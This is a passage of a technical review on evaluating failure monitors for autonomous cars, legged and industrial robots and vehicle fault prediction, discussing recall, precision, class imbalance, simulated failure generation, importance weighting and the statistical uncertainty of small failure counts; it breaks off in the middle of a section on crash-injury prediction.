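Other methods choose which labels to change in different ways. *From Data to Decision* (2025), on failures in optical networks, describes one that groups the normal examples into clusters, finds the cluster closest to the failures and flips about 20% of its labels. Ayotunde and colleagues also relabel safe windows, but they use a model's uncertainty about each window as a guide.

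## Simulated driving

A driving simulator can produce new failures, whereas weighted losses, resampling and relabelling are ways to get more out of failures already recorded. Researchers can thicken the fog until the car leaves the road, or make another driver cut in ten times with a different gap each time. A program can then find the exact frame in which a crash begins and label the seconds before it.

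A monitor's score depends heavily on whether researchers count frames or crashes. If it warns for one of the three seconds before every crash, its recall is about 33% by frame and 100% by crash.

### Learning only from normal driving

SelfOracle, the monitor in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, needs no unsafe examples because it is trained only on camera images from normal driving. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels can serve as a danger score.

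SelfOracle also sets its threshold from normal driving data. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on normal images, and the engineer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate. In the paper's example, the mean error is about 0.038 and only 1% of normal images should exceed 0.065, so an engineer who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate sets the threshold there. The procedure doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate, because it uses no data from failures.

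The tests used three simulated tracks and three neural networks that steer from camera images. Nine of the 72 simulations kept the weather and light of the training data, and the rest added darkness, rain, snow or fog. An alarm counted as a catch only if it came in a 3-second window that ended more than 4 seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table gives totals for the autoencoder with the highest recall at the 5% setting.

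| Chosen false-alarm rate | Measured in normal conditions | Measured in unusual conditions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77% | 28% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 56% | 32% |

In unusual conditions, SelfOracle at the 5% setting had an accuracy of 87.5% and caught 405 of the 526 dangerous windows. A system that never warned would have had a higher accuracy, 94.3%, while missing all 526.

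SelfOracle's main weakness is that it detects unusual scenes, which are often safe. Its false-alarm rate, measured only on windows that led to no crash, more than doubled when the weather changed. The alarm probably sounded for much longer than 11.9% suggests. The paper counts a run of consecutive false alarms once, because the first would have triggered a response, and leaves the repeats out of the total number of safe windows. In these conditions, it counts 16,242 safe windows for one autoencoder that never raised an alarm, but only 8,649 for the one in the table at the 5% setting. If the missing windows are all repeats, the alarm was on during about 53% of safe windows.

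SelfOracle's performance hardly fell when the required warning time grew to about 6 seconds. The paper suggests this was because the simulated weather worsened gradually, so the images were already unusual long before the car got into trouble. SelfOracle may therefore have been reacting to the unusual images rather than detecting an approaching crash.

### Forecasting a safety margin

A car can be safe even when part of its software is wrong. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but keeps a safe distance from it. The paper's monitor therefore forecasts how close the car as a whole will come to breaking a safety rule.

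For a simulated car, the safety metric is the distance from the centre of the track minus 5 metres. A value of −4 is comfortably safe, −0.2 is a near miss, and zero or more is a violation. The monitor uses the last 3 seconds of this metric and of the steering network's output, together with the weather and the car's starting position. It forecasts the metric for each of the next 3 seconds, roughly the time a person needs to take over at 30 miles an hour.

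The forecast is a set of quantiles. The true value should stay below the 0.995 quantile 99.5% of the time, so a cautious engineer warns whenever that quantile reaches zero. If *y* is the true value and *ŷ* the forecast for quantile *q*, the training loss is

*q*(*y* − *ŷ*) when the forecast is too low, and (1 − *q*)(*ŷ* − *y*) when it is too high.

At *q* = 0.995, the penalty for underestimating the danger by a metre is 199 times the penalty for overestimating it by a metre. This resembles a cost-weighted loss, but applies to distances instead of labels.

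Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks. The table shows results for the network that did best on their preferred score. The results are averaged over 30 training runs and cover about 149 unsafe windows.

| Quantile | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56 | 13 | 63% | 88% |
| 0.95 | 12 | 55 | 92% | 71% |
| 0.995 | 2 | 97 | 98.5% | 60.5% |

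These results are good, but they come from a small dataset in which violations are unusually common. It has 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds, and about 59 of them contain a violation in the part used for testing. The windows overlap, so the 149 unsafe windows represent far fewer independent events. The published tables also omit the number of safe windows, so readers can't calculate the false-alarm rate or estimate precision on an ordinary road.

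A second test, on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway, shows how much precision depends on how common unsafe windows are. One rule limited the aircraft's distance from the centreline and another limited its angle to it. At the 0.995 quantile, the monitor raised about 4,000 false alarms for the distance rule and 4,800 for the angle rule. Precision was 92% for distance and 31% for angle, mainly because the same flights contained about 49,000 unsafe windows under the distance rule and only 2,270 under the angle rule.

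Forecasting a margin helps when unsafe examples are scarce because safe windows also carry information about danger. With a yes/no label, a car 1 metre from the centre and one 4.8 metres from it count as equally safe, but the margin shows that the second nearly broke the rule. The forecaster still has to learn what happens near and beyond the limit. Recall was lower for the angle rule, at 93% compared with nearly 100%. Sharifi and colleagues conclude that a large and varied set of violations is crucial. The method also needs a margin that the machine can measure while moving.

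### Searching for the monitor's mistakes

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) uses a monitor's errors to choose which simulations to run next. The monitor reads messages inside Apollo, Baidu's driving software, including detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands. From these, it estimates whether the car will collide within 3 seconds.

They tested it in two settings in CARLA, a driving simulator. On a highway, six other vehicles cut in or braked suddenly, and at an intersection, five others crossed or turned. Random speeds, positions and timings led to collisions in 25 of 100 highway test runs and 92 of 177 intersection runs. But only 2.7% of highway frames and 8.7% of intersection frames fell within 3 seconds of a collision, so the other frames outnumbered them by about 36:1 and 10:1.

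The table compares monitors whose thresholds are set for a 5% false-alarm rate. "Time to collision" is a handwritten rule based on the distances and speeds of nearby vehicles.

| Monitor | Highway recall | Highway precision | Intersection recall | Intersection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23% | 13% | 22% | 33% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 16% | 53% | 50% |
| EvoEye, before the search | 47% | 20% | 76% | 56% |
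| EvoEye, after the search | 54% | 24% | 78% | 56% |

A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a monitor that checks every frame. The 3 seconds before a collision contain about 59 frames, or about 20 a second, so at that rate the monitor wrongly flags an average of one frame per second during safe driving. With the rate set at 1%, EvoEye's recall before the search was 18% on the highway and 54% at the intersection.

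Requiring several flagged frames in a row reduces brief false alarms, but it can change which monitor catches more collisions. When one flagged frame was enough, SelfOracle caught 97% of highway collisions and EvoEye's monitor caught 81%. When Cheng and colleagues required ten in a row, SelfOracle caught 12% and EvoEye's monitor caught 35%. Under the one-frame rule, however, even a program that flagged 5% of frames at random would have a 95% chance of flagging at least one of the 59 frames before a collision.

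Using three consecutive frames, at a 1% false-alarm rate, EvoEye's monitor caught 33% of highway collisions and 83% of intersection collisions. Successful warnings came just over 2 seconds before impact on average. Cheng and colleagues took the 3-second limit from research on tightening seat belts before a crash, and caution that it may not leave enough time to prevent one.

The search for mistakes works as follows:

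1. Score each completed run by the average gap between the monitor's danger score and the true label, which is 0 or 1. Missed collisions and false alarms both raise this error.
2. Pick an earlier run at random and either change its settings slightly or draw entirely new ones. Slight changes are more likely where errors are large or uneven and few runs have tried similar settings.
3. After ten new runs, retrain the monitor on all the data and recalculate the errors.

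Five rounds add 50 simulations. On the highway, these raised recall at the 5% setting from 47% to 54%, while 50 random simulations raised it to 51%. The results are averages of three training runs, and recall before the search had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between runs, so the advantage over random simulations could be chance. Searching for crashes regardless of whether the monitor already predicted them left recall at 47%.

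The gains were larger on collisions that the original monitor had missed, where highway recall rose from 25% to 40%. Some of that rise would be expected from any retraining, because Cheng and colleagues chose cases that the original monitor had failed on. Retraining on random simulations is a fairer comparison, and it raised recall to only 29%. The difference is the best evidence that searching for the monitor's mistakes is worth the effort.

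### Turning near misses into crashes

Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, use forecasts to find failures in driving software. Their program, Foresee, searches a collision-free simulation for moments when another road user came close to the car or its expected path. It extracts several seconds around the riskiest moments, changes the other vehicle's model or steering, and reruns each clip.

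For one driving system, Foresee chose up to four moments from each of 103 collision-free routes and made 10-second clips. It found about 94 collisions, compared with 65 when SelfOracle chose the moments and 33 when they were chosen at random. Trying every second of every route found 233 collisions, but only 3.5 per hour of simulation, compared with 14.6 for Foresee. Foresee's advantage was smaller on a second driving system, where it found 28 collisions, SelfOracle found 23 and random choice found 21.

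These figures measure how well Foresee directs testing. Naziri and Stocco don't report its recall, precision or warning time as a monitor. They trained a classifier to predict which close encounters would become collisions after such changes, using time to collision, distance and relative speed. Its precision was 12% to 41%, so most of the encounters it flagged did not lead to a crash. Near misses are useful for finding failures, but they are poor substitutes for failures as training labels.

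It is also uncertain how realistic the new crashes are. Naziri and Stocco describe their changes as small, but the program draws the other vehicle's steering at random from the full range the simulator accepts. A collision found this way shows that the driving software can fail, but not how often it would fail on a road.

### What generated failures do to the scores

Learning from normal driving is the only approach here that can work before anyone has recorded a failure, but it produces many false alarms when conditions change. Forecasting a margin makes better use of safe data, if there is a margin to measure. Generating failures can help almost any monitor, including a margin forecaster. Cheng and colleagues' comparison favours training on failures over training on normal driving alone, but the comparison doesn't suit SelfOracle, which uses only camera images, where a dangerous cut-in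 may look ordinary.

Simulators that generate failures have a different mix of safe and dangerous situations from the road. These researchers chose weather, speeds and positions to cover many conditions, without matching how often each occurs in traffic. The measured precision therefore applies only to the test, since precision depends on prevalence, as the earlier formula shows. If a test has no safe examples, every alarm is correct and precision is always 100%. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which tests monitors that compare a driving model's written reasoning with its planned path, uses such a set and reports only the number of alarms.

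If researchers know how often each situation occurs on the road, they can use importance weights to correct for the difference between simulated and real frequencies. Each simulated run gets a weight equal to its probability on the road divided by its probability in the simulator. In the following example, a simulator runs 10,000 encounters and makes dangerous ones far more common than they are on the road.

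| Encounter | Share on road | Share in simulator | Weight | Runs | Crashes | Crashes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98.9% | 50% | 1.978 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ordinary cut-in | 1% | 30% | 0.0333 | 3,000 | 60 | 30 | 147 |
| Violent cut-in | 0.1% | 20% | 0.005 | 2,000 | 600 | 570 | 280 |

The simulator produces 660 crashes. After weighting, they count as 60 × 0.0333 + 600 × 0.005 = 5, so the estimated crash rate on the road is 5 in 10,000. Weighting the caught crashes and false alarms the same way gives the monitor's expected performance on the road.

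| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | 6.6% | 0.05% |
| Recall | 91% | 77% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.7% | 0.26% |
| Precision | 58% | 13% |

Recall falls because the monitor misses half the crashes in ordinary cut-ins, which cause 40% of crashes on the road but only 9% in the simulator. Changing only the crash rate, to 0.05%, and keeping the unweighted recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 1% instead of 13%, because weighting changes those two rates as well.

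Calibration also changes between the simulator and the road. Suppose the monitor can't distinguish ordinary cut-ins from violent ones. In the simulator, 660 of 5,000 cut-ins end in a crash, so it learns to predict a 13% chance of a crash for each. On the road, the chance would be 4.5%, because violent cut-ins make up a much smaller share of the total.

### Accelerated testing with rare events

Importance weights also reduce the number of simulations needed to estimate a crash rate. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes the unweighted method, which draws situations as often as they occur in natural traffic and divides the number of crashes by the number of tests. At a crash rate of 0.05%, this method needs about 200,000 runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the estimate. The weighted simulator in the example needs about 3,200.

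Engineers can compare an estimate for natural traffic with human driving, which they cannot do with an unweighted count of staged crashes. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) gives a human benchmark of 1.26 fatal cases per 100 million miles.

Dangerous scenarios are hard to sample well. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) describes a program that repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the settings that caused trouble. It produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as ordinary random sampling. According to the paper, however, the weights that correct for this shift become numerically unstable when a scenario has many variables. If a simulation changes the probabilities of 100 independent choices, the run's weight is the product of 100 ratios. A hundred ratios of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred ratios of 1.1 to about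 13,800, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations while keeping the estimated crash rate unbiased. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, the training data omit long stretches in which other road users behave as expected and keep moments that demand action, such as a driver running a red light. The method applies Liu and Feng's earlier argument about learning from rare events.

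The researchers also drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with virtual traffic. Henry Liu's group reports in a poster that the method makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient than testing in natural traffic.

*Flow to Rare Events* (2024) instead learns the distribution of risky events from recorded driving. It uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that can generate new examples and calculate how probable each one is. Importance weighting requires both. A flow can also represent more complicated patterns than the bell-shaped distribution that an earlier method assumed.

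The weights can't correct every difference between simulation and road. If the simulator never produces a type of crash, weighting can't account for it, and if the assumed road frequencies are wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. Weights also don't fix unrealistic sensors or vehicle behaviour, and Cheng and colleagues give this lack of realism as a reason to validate their monitor on data from real cars.

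Accelerated testing is also much better for measuring missed crashes than false alarms. In the example, the ten false alarms in routine encounters make up about three quarters of the weighted total. The estimated precision would have been 19% with five such false alarms and 10% with fifteen. A team therefore still needs a lot of uneventful driving to measure false alarms.

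## Tests on physical robots

Physical robots encounter things that simulators leave out or simplify, such as a thread that catches or a vine hidden under leaves. But collecting failures on a physical robot is slow, and some failures damage the robot, so most of the recall figures in this section rest on 22 or fewer unsafe examples.

### An arm that fits aircraft fasteners

*Improving Failure Prediction in Aircraft Fastener Assembly Using Synthetic Data* (Lahr, Savazzi and colleagues, 2025) studies an industrial arm, the Kuka KR16, as it threads collars onto bolts. A collar is an aircraft nut that sheds part of its body during tightening and is then as hard to remove as a rivet. Cameras can't see the thread, so the monitor uses the forces and torques measured at the arm's wrist. The arm worked in a laboratory (Lahr, Silva and colleagues, 2023, *Kinematic and dynamic data from a robotic assembly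 of aeronautical threaded fasteners*). Of its 479 attempts, 306 (63.9%) mounted the collar, 112 (23.4%) left it unmounted, and 61 (12.7%) ended in a jam.

In an earlier study of the task, *Online prediction of threading task failure using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), a neural network predicted the outcome while the arm was still working. This shortened the task by 10.9%, but Lahr and colleagues report that all three of the study's models had a recall of zero for jams and labelled about 80% of them "mounted". A model that got everything right except the jams would still be 87% accurate, so accuracy would have hidden much of the problem.

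Lahr and colleagues therefore judged their new models by two other measures. The first is precision for "mounted", the share of assemblies the model classifies as "mounted" that really are. A faulty fastener that passes as mounted may stay in the aircraft, which is worse than a needless check of a good one. The second is recall for "jammed", the share of actual jams that the model detects. A robot that recognises a jam can stop before it damages the part. They didn't use F1 because their two measures concern different classes.

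Neither measure counts false alarms directly. A model could score well on both by labeling nearly every assembly "jammed" and labeling only the few predicted with the highest confidence "mounted". Precision for "mounted" also depends on how common faults are. Lahr and colleagues mention screwdriving data with failure rates as low as 0.4%. At that rate, a model that labeled every assembly "mounted" would have a precision of 99.6%.

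They trained five kinds of neural network, each with and without data on the collar's rotation, in four ways:

- on the original data
- on the original data, with extra weight on the rarer classes
- on balanced data, in which SMOTE raised each class to 243 examples
- on a larger set, in which SMOTE raised each class to 972.

All the recordings start when the collar first touches the bolt, so interpolating between them is probably less risky than interpolating between drone windows, which can begin at any point in a manoeuvre. The test set contained 96 real assemblies and no synthetic ones.

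The table shows recall for jams, with standard deviations over ten rounds of training.

| Network | Original data | Class weights | Balanced SMOTE | Four times more SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without rotation data** | | | | |
| Fully connected | 0.00 | 0.81 ± 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Convolutional | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.20 ± 0.21 | 0.25 ± 0.04 | 0.42 ± 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.00 | 0.37 ± 0.26 | 0.17 ± 0.15 | 0.08 ± 0.15 |
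| Transformer | 0.00 | 0.34 ± 0.43 | 0.42 ± 0.12 | 0.75 ± 0.09 |
| Vision transformer | 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | 0.17 ± 0.08 |
| **With rotation data** | | | | |
| Fully connected | 0.00 | 0.57 ± 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Convolutional | 0.00 | 0.48 ± 0.29 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.17 ± 0.05 |
| LSTM | 0.00 | 0.42 ± 0.24 | 0.17 ± 0.15 | 0.42 ± 0.15 |
| Transformer | 0.00 | 0.36 ± 0.37 | 0.75 ± 0.11 | 0.00 |
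| Vision transformer | 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.08 | 0.25 ± 0.06 |

On the original data, nine of the ten models detected no jams. Balanced SMOTE raised the recall of one of them, the vision transformer with rotation data, from 0.00 to 0.92. The fully connected network still detected none with either amount of SMOTE, but class weights raised its recall to 0.81.

Lahr and colleagues conclude that SMOTE is more effective and stable than class weights, but class weights gave higher jam recall. Averaged over the table's ten rows, recall was 0.03 on the original data, 0.36 with class weights, 0.32 with balanced SMOTE and 0.23 with the larger SMOTE set. The case for SMOTE rests on precision and stability. Mean precision for "mounted" was 0.81 on the original data and 0.84 with balanced SMOTE, but only 0.70 with class weights. The results with class weights also varied widely from one round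 of training to the next. The comparison doesn't include the simplest remedy, which is to lower the threshold for jams on the original data.

A model can fail to identify any jams and still reject most of them as faulty. The vision transformer without rotation data had a recall of zero for jams when trained on the original data, yet its precision for "mounted" was 0.95, the highest in the study. The test set contained about 60 mounted collars, so at most about three faulty assemblies passed as mounted. The model must have labelled most jams "not mounted". This error could lead the robot to attempt the wrong repair, but it would still stop a bad fastener from passing. The model with a jam recall of 0.92 had a precision of 0.89 for "mounted", so up to seven faulty assemblies could have passed.

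### Choosing the best of forty models

The test set contained about a dozen jams. The recalls after SMOTE all match whole numbers of detected jams out of 12, so the recall of 0.92 probably means the model detected 11 of 12. The 95% confidence interval for 11 of 12 runs from 65% to 99%, and it doesn't account for how Lahr and colleagues chose the model.

The vision transformer's true recall may be well below 92%, because it was chosen as the best of 40 combinations of network, input and treatment, each tuned over 100 trials. The best of many noisy results is usually better than the same model would achieve on new data. If 40 models all had a true recall of 60%, and each were tested on its own 12 jams, there would be a 55% chance that at least one caught 11 or more. This is only an illustration, since the real models differed in quality and were tested on the same jams. The vision transformer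 is still probably better at finding jams than most of the others, because a model with a true recall of 30% would almost never catch 11 of 12.

Its results also changed sharply with small changes in the training data. Jam recall fell from 0.92 to 0.33 without the rotation data, and to 0.25 with four times as much SMOTE data. The tuning may explain some of this, because it selected for the highest precision on "mounted" rather than for jam recall, and it produced a different network design for each data combination.

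Lahr and colleagues ran statistical tests on three leading models and found highly significant differences in jam recall (*p* < 0.001). The tests compared ten rounds of training, which shared most of their data. They show that the ranking holds when the models are retrained, but not that it would hold for a new set of jams. The vision transformer probably detected 11 jams and the next best of the three nine. A test with 100 new jams would compare the models more reliably, and would take about 790 assemblies at the laboratory's jam rate.

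### A robot that gets stuck in a forest

*ForEnt* (Kirdwichai and Tarapore, 2026) describes the forest recordings that Ayotunde and colleagues used. The four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, walked 1.7 km through eight woodland sites in Southampton, England. It got stuck 69 times, or about once every 25 metres. It tripped 33 times, mostly on fallen logs, and vegetation caught its legs 21 times. Its body came to rest on a log or branch ten times, with its feet partly off the ground, and its feet sank into soft soil five times.

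To label these events, a program first looked for periods of more than 3 seconds in which the robot moved at least 0.3 metres per second slower than commanded. A person then checked the video and sensor logs, discarded ordinary stops and turns, and recorded the cause and severity of each remaining event. Shorter snags don't count as unsafe under this rule, though warnings about them could be useful.

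An existing detector of entangled legs had a recall of only 16.8% across all of these recordings. It uses a physical model to calculate the expected torques in the leg joints, and raises an alarm when the measured torques differ too much. It worked on stretches where the robot walked at a steady speed with a stable body. However, it assumes that the robot's torso moves smoothly, and uneven ground and vegetation keep jolting the torso.

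Predictions from camera images were also often wrong. Kirdwichai and Tarapore tested four versions of a program that uses images to predict whether a robot can cross the ground ahead. On the image sequence with waterlogged soil, the four versions were only 11% to 20% accurate, because bog looks like firm ground.

Ayotunde and colleagues tested their own monitor, U-Balance, on the robot's motion data. Before training, U-Balance relabels some safe windows as unsafe if the robot moved erratically in them. It relabelled 129 windows for the forest robot, which raised the unsafe share of the training data from 24% to 32%. Averaged over 30 training runs, recall was 0.776 and precision was 0.408. The same network without relabelling had a recall of 0.674 and a precision of 0.370.

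The test set has 164 windows, 22 of them unsafe. On average, the monitor catches about 17 of the unsafe windows, misses five and raises 25 false alarms. Its accuracy is about 82%, lower than the 87% of a monitor that never warns. Its false-alarm rate is about 17%, too high for a robot meant to survey a forest without constant help.

### Twenty-two windows from about three events

If the 22 unsafe windows were independent, the 95% interval for U-Balance's recall would run from 57% to 90%. They aren't, for two reasons.

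First, one event can fill several windows. After the robot got stuck, the person steering it kept commanding it forward for about 3 seconds before trying to free it. If it was still stuck after 10 to 15 seconds, somebody lifted it out. A single event could therefore last longer than two 5-second windows, and those windows would show the same robot held by the same vine.

The second is that the windows seem to overlap. The full dataset has 1,933 windows, which would last 161 minutes if placed end to end, but the camera recorded only about 82 minutes of images. Neighbouring windows therefore probably share about half their data.

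The 69 events produced 490 unsafe windows, or about seven each. At that rate, the 22 unsafe windows in the test set come from about three events. Even if a monitor caught three out of three independent events, the interval for its recall would start at 44%. Ayotunde and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of unsafe windows makes their estimates less precise.

Repeating the training 30 times doesn't solve this, because every run is scored on the same 22 windows. The repeats measure how much the result depends on the random start of training. This randomness alone gave recall a standard deviation of 0.152, or more than three windows.

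The same caution applies to the comparison with 14 other ways of rebalancing the data. U-Balance had the highest F1, at 0.522, followed by the wider-margin loss LDAM at 0.499. SMOTE scored 0.408, below the 0.450 of the untreated network. Class weights scored 0.437, but they were set so that an unsafe window counted only about 2% more than a safe one, which barely tested weighting. One method, which replaces groups of similar safe windows with their average, had a higher recall than U-Balance, at 0.797, because it raised alarms on most windows, safe or unsafe. Its AUROC was 0.418, so it ranked windows worse than chance.

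### Detecting failures and recovering from them

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor of the same name, developed at Siemens, whose alarms start a recovery routine. The monitor takes camera images and the written task instruction as input. It learned first from 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, then from a small number of labelled ones. About five times a second, it estimates which phase of the task the robot is in, whether something has gone wrong and whether the task is complete.

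The physical test used two arms that picked up a reel, passed it from one to the other and packed it in a box. The simulated test used two arms that sorted tools. Each test had 40 trials.

| | Real reel packing | Simulated tool sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 18 | 12 |
| Failures caught | 15 | 11 |
| Successful recoveries | 13 | 11 |
| Trials completed | 35 | 39 |
| False recoveries started | 0 | 0 |

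The three missed failures and two failed recoveries would account for the five real trials that the robots didn't complete. The physical robots therefore recovered from 13 of 18 failures, or 72%, although the monitor caught 83% of them.

The difference between 15 of 18 and 11 of 12 is far too small to show that real failures are harder to detect. The tasks also differed, so even a large difference might have come from the task. There were no false recoveries in 40 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as 7.2% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a factory that packed 1,000 reels a day might have 72 needless interruptions a day.

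Ajith and colleagues also tested RoboMonitor on 66 recorded episodes. With 52 labelled training episodes, it identified the phase correctly 93.1% of the time, but its AUPRC for failures was only 45.9%. With 100, phase accuracy rose by half a percentage point, while AUPRC for failures rose to 72.0%. A developer who looked only at phase accuracy would have seen little reason to collect the extra labels.

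The same mistake could lead a developer to choose the wrong monitor. With 52 training episodes, another monitor, Robometer, had a lower phase accuracy than RoboMonitor, 88.8%, but a higher AUPRC for failures, 59.4%. RoboMonitor had the higher AUPRC for failures only with the larger training set. The extra episodes probably helped because they contained more failures. Failures are rare enough in the training data that Ajith and colleagues give them extra weight in the loss.

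### Reading the robot's own neural network

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, built a monitor that uses the internal activity of the neural network controlling the robot. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. A program then names a feature after a situation, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", if that situation nearly always holds when the feature is active. The monitor learns how the named features behave in successful and failed attempts. When it raises an alarm, it can list the features that contributed most.

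In one set of simulated tasks, the monitor caught 99% of 77 failures and raised false alarms in 3% of 88 successful attempts, with an AUROC of 0.991. On a physical arm running the same type of controller, its AUROC was 0.70 for putting a pot and lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups. The intervals around both of these values include 0.5, the AUROC expected from random scores.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried several variants of the monitor and reported the best for each task. The best variant caught 8 of 11 failures on the stove task and 8 of 14 on the cup task. Each raised a false alarm on one of eight successful attempts. They fixed the designs before training any, but picked the best after seeing the scores, and a different design did best on each task. The physical results therefore have a milder form of the selection problem in the fastener study.

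The failures were also very similar. All 11 on the stove task involved the lid, and all 14 on the cup task came from one arrangement of the cups. The cup monitor caught all six attempts that failed on the second cup but none of the four that failed on the first. Its overall recall of 57% doesn't describe either type of failure well, and it would give almost no warnings if a robot failed mostly on the first cup.

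Ahmed and colleagues attribute the poor physical results to recordings that contain little of each failure. A person stopped the arm about two seconds after an attempt went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed what happened after it went wrong. In simulations with another controller, OpenVLA, failed attempts ran until time was up, and 64% to 66% of their frames came after the attempt went wrong.

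To check whether the small number of attempts was the cause instead, they cut the OpenVLA data down to the same numbers of failures and successes as in the physical tests. The median AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. On the physical robot, increasing the training data from 6 to 14 attempts brought no improvement. The number of attempts alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result. However, the AUROC varied by about 0.1 depending on which attempts were randomly chosen, which could hide a modest gain from more training data.

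The controller, the tasks and the cameras also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that early stopping was the cause. A more direct test would be to cut the simulated failures off two seconds after they began and check whether the AUROC fell. If it did, the high simulated scores would be partly due to the long wait after each failure, which a careful operator wouldn't allow on a real robot.

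### What small counts leave uncertain

Some of these difficulties would be hard to discover in a simulator, because its designers would have to know in advance that bog can look like firm soil to a camera, or that a person will stop a failing arm within two seconds. Physical tests reveal such problems even with few trials. One sequence through a bog is enough to show that a camera-based monitor can fail there, but not how often it will fail in forests generally.

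The table gives 95% intervals for recall as if all the failures were independent and the researchers had tested only one model. The true uncertainty is greater in most rows.

| Monitor | Unsafe examples caught | Interval for recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasteners, best model | about 11 of 12 jams | 65–99% | not reported |
| U-Balance, forest robot | about 17 of 22 windows | 57–90% | about 25 in 142 safe windows |
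| RoboMonitor, real reels | 15 of 18 failures | 61–94% | 0 in 40 trials |
| Internal features, stove | 8 of 11 failures | 43–90% | 1 in 8 successes |
| Internal features, cups | 8 of 14 failures | 33–79% | 1 in 8 successes |

All five intervals overlap, so the table would not support a ranking of the monitors even if their tasks were the same. RoboMonitor's recall was 83% in real tests and 92% in simulated ones. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between recalls of 83% and 92%, researchers would need about 240 failures in each setting. The physical robots failed 18 times in 40 trials, and at that rate they would need about 540 trials to produce enough failures.

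The false-alarm figures are even less certain. In the stove test, 11 of 19 attempts failed, and eight of the monitor's nine alarms were correct. One false alarm in eight successful attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 47%. If only 5% of attempts failed in regular use, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 23%. At the extremes of the false-alarm interval, precision could be as low as 8% or as high as 63%. Successful attempts are easy to collect once a robot works well, and a few hundred more would narrow this range considerably.

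## Records from vehicles in service

Unlike the robot tests, vehicles in everyday use produce huge amounts of uneventful operation and failures that nobody staged. However, public datasets contain little of the uneventful operation. Their compilers usually gather as many failures as they can find and add a sample of everything else, so the share of failures in the data is a poor estimate of the risk on the road.

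### What a missed fault costs Scania

In 2016, Scania released records of faults in its trucks' air-pressure systems for a competition at a data-analysis symposium (*SCANIA Component X dataset*, 2024). The model picks out which of these human-driven trucks a mechanic should check. Scania set the cost of a needless check at 10 and the cost of a missed fault, which may lead to a breakdown, at 500.

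The training data contain 60,000 examples, 1,000 of them faulty. The table shows what four policies would cost on these data. The two models in the middle are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Faults missed | Needless checks | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check no trucks | 1,000 | 0 | 98.3% | 500,000 |
| Model with 80% recall, 0.5% false alarms | 200 | 295 | 99.2% | 102,950 |
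| Model with 95% recall, 3% false alarms | 50 | 1,770 | 97.0% | 42,700 |
| Check every truck | 0 | 59,000 | 1.7% | 590,000 |

The model with 95% recall is less accurate than checking no trucks, but it costs about a twelfth as much. By the cost-based threshold described earlier, a truck is worth checking if it has more than a 1 in 51 chance of being faulty.

Scania's newer Component X dataset contains time series, so a model can also learn from how a truck's readings change. In both this dataset and the older one, an alarm means sending the truck to a workshop, where a mechanic can check whether the alarm was right. A monitor in a moving car has only seconds to respond, and a false alarm may make the car brake in traffic.

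### Predicting injuries when automated cars crash

*Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses crash reports that US regulators require from companies running automated vehicles. Removing duplicates and incomplete records left 1,477 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Of these, 1,336 (90.5%) caused no injuries, 109 (7.4%) caused minor injuries, and 32 (2.2%) caused moderate or serious injuries or a death. The paper's model predicts which of these three classes a crash belongs to.

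Synthetic oversampling can add artificial injury crashes to the training data, but some of them may be implausible. Li and colleagues therefore screen them with a committee of models:

1. A normalizing flow generates more artificial injury crashes than the training data need. There are about 22 real crashes of the gravest class to learn from, and the paper's formulas call for about 345 artificial ones.
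2. Three kinds of model learn to predict injuries from real crashes only. These form the committee, and none of them is of the same type as the final classifier.
3. Each artificial crash gets up to four scores: the average probability the committee gives to its label, the lead of that label over the next most likely one, the share of the committee that would choose it, and how close the crash lies to other records.
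4. Within each class, the crashes that no other crash matches or beats on every score rank first. The best 122 or so of the gravest class join the training data.

The table compares the results with those of a model that always predicts "no injury". Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, and balanced accuracy is the average of the three recalls.

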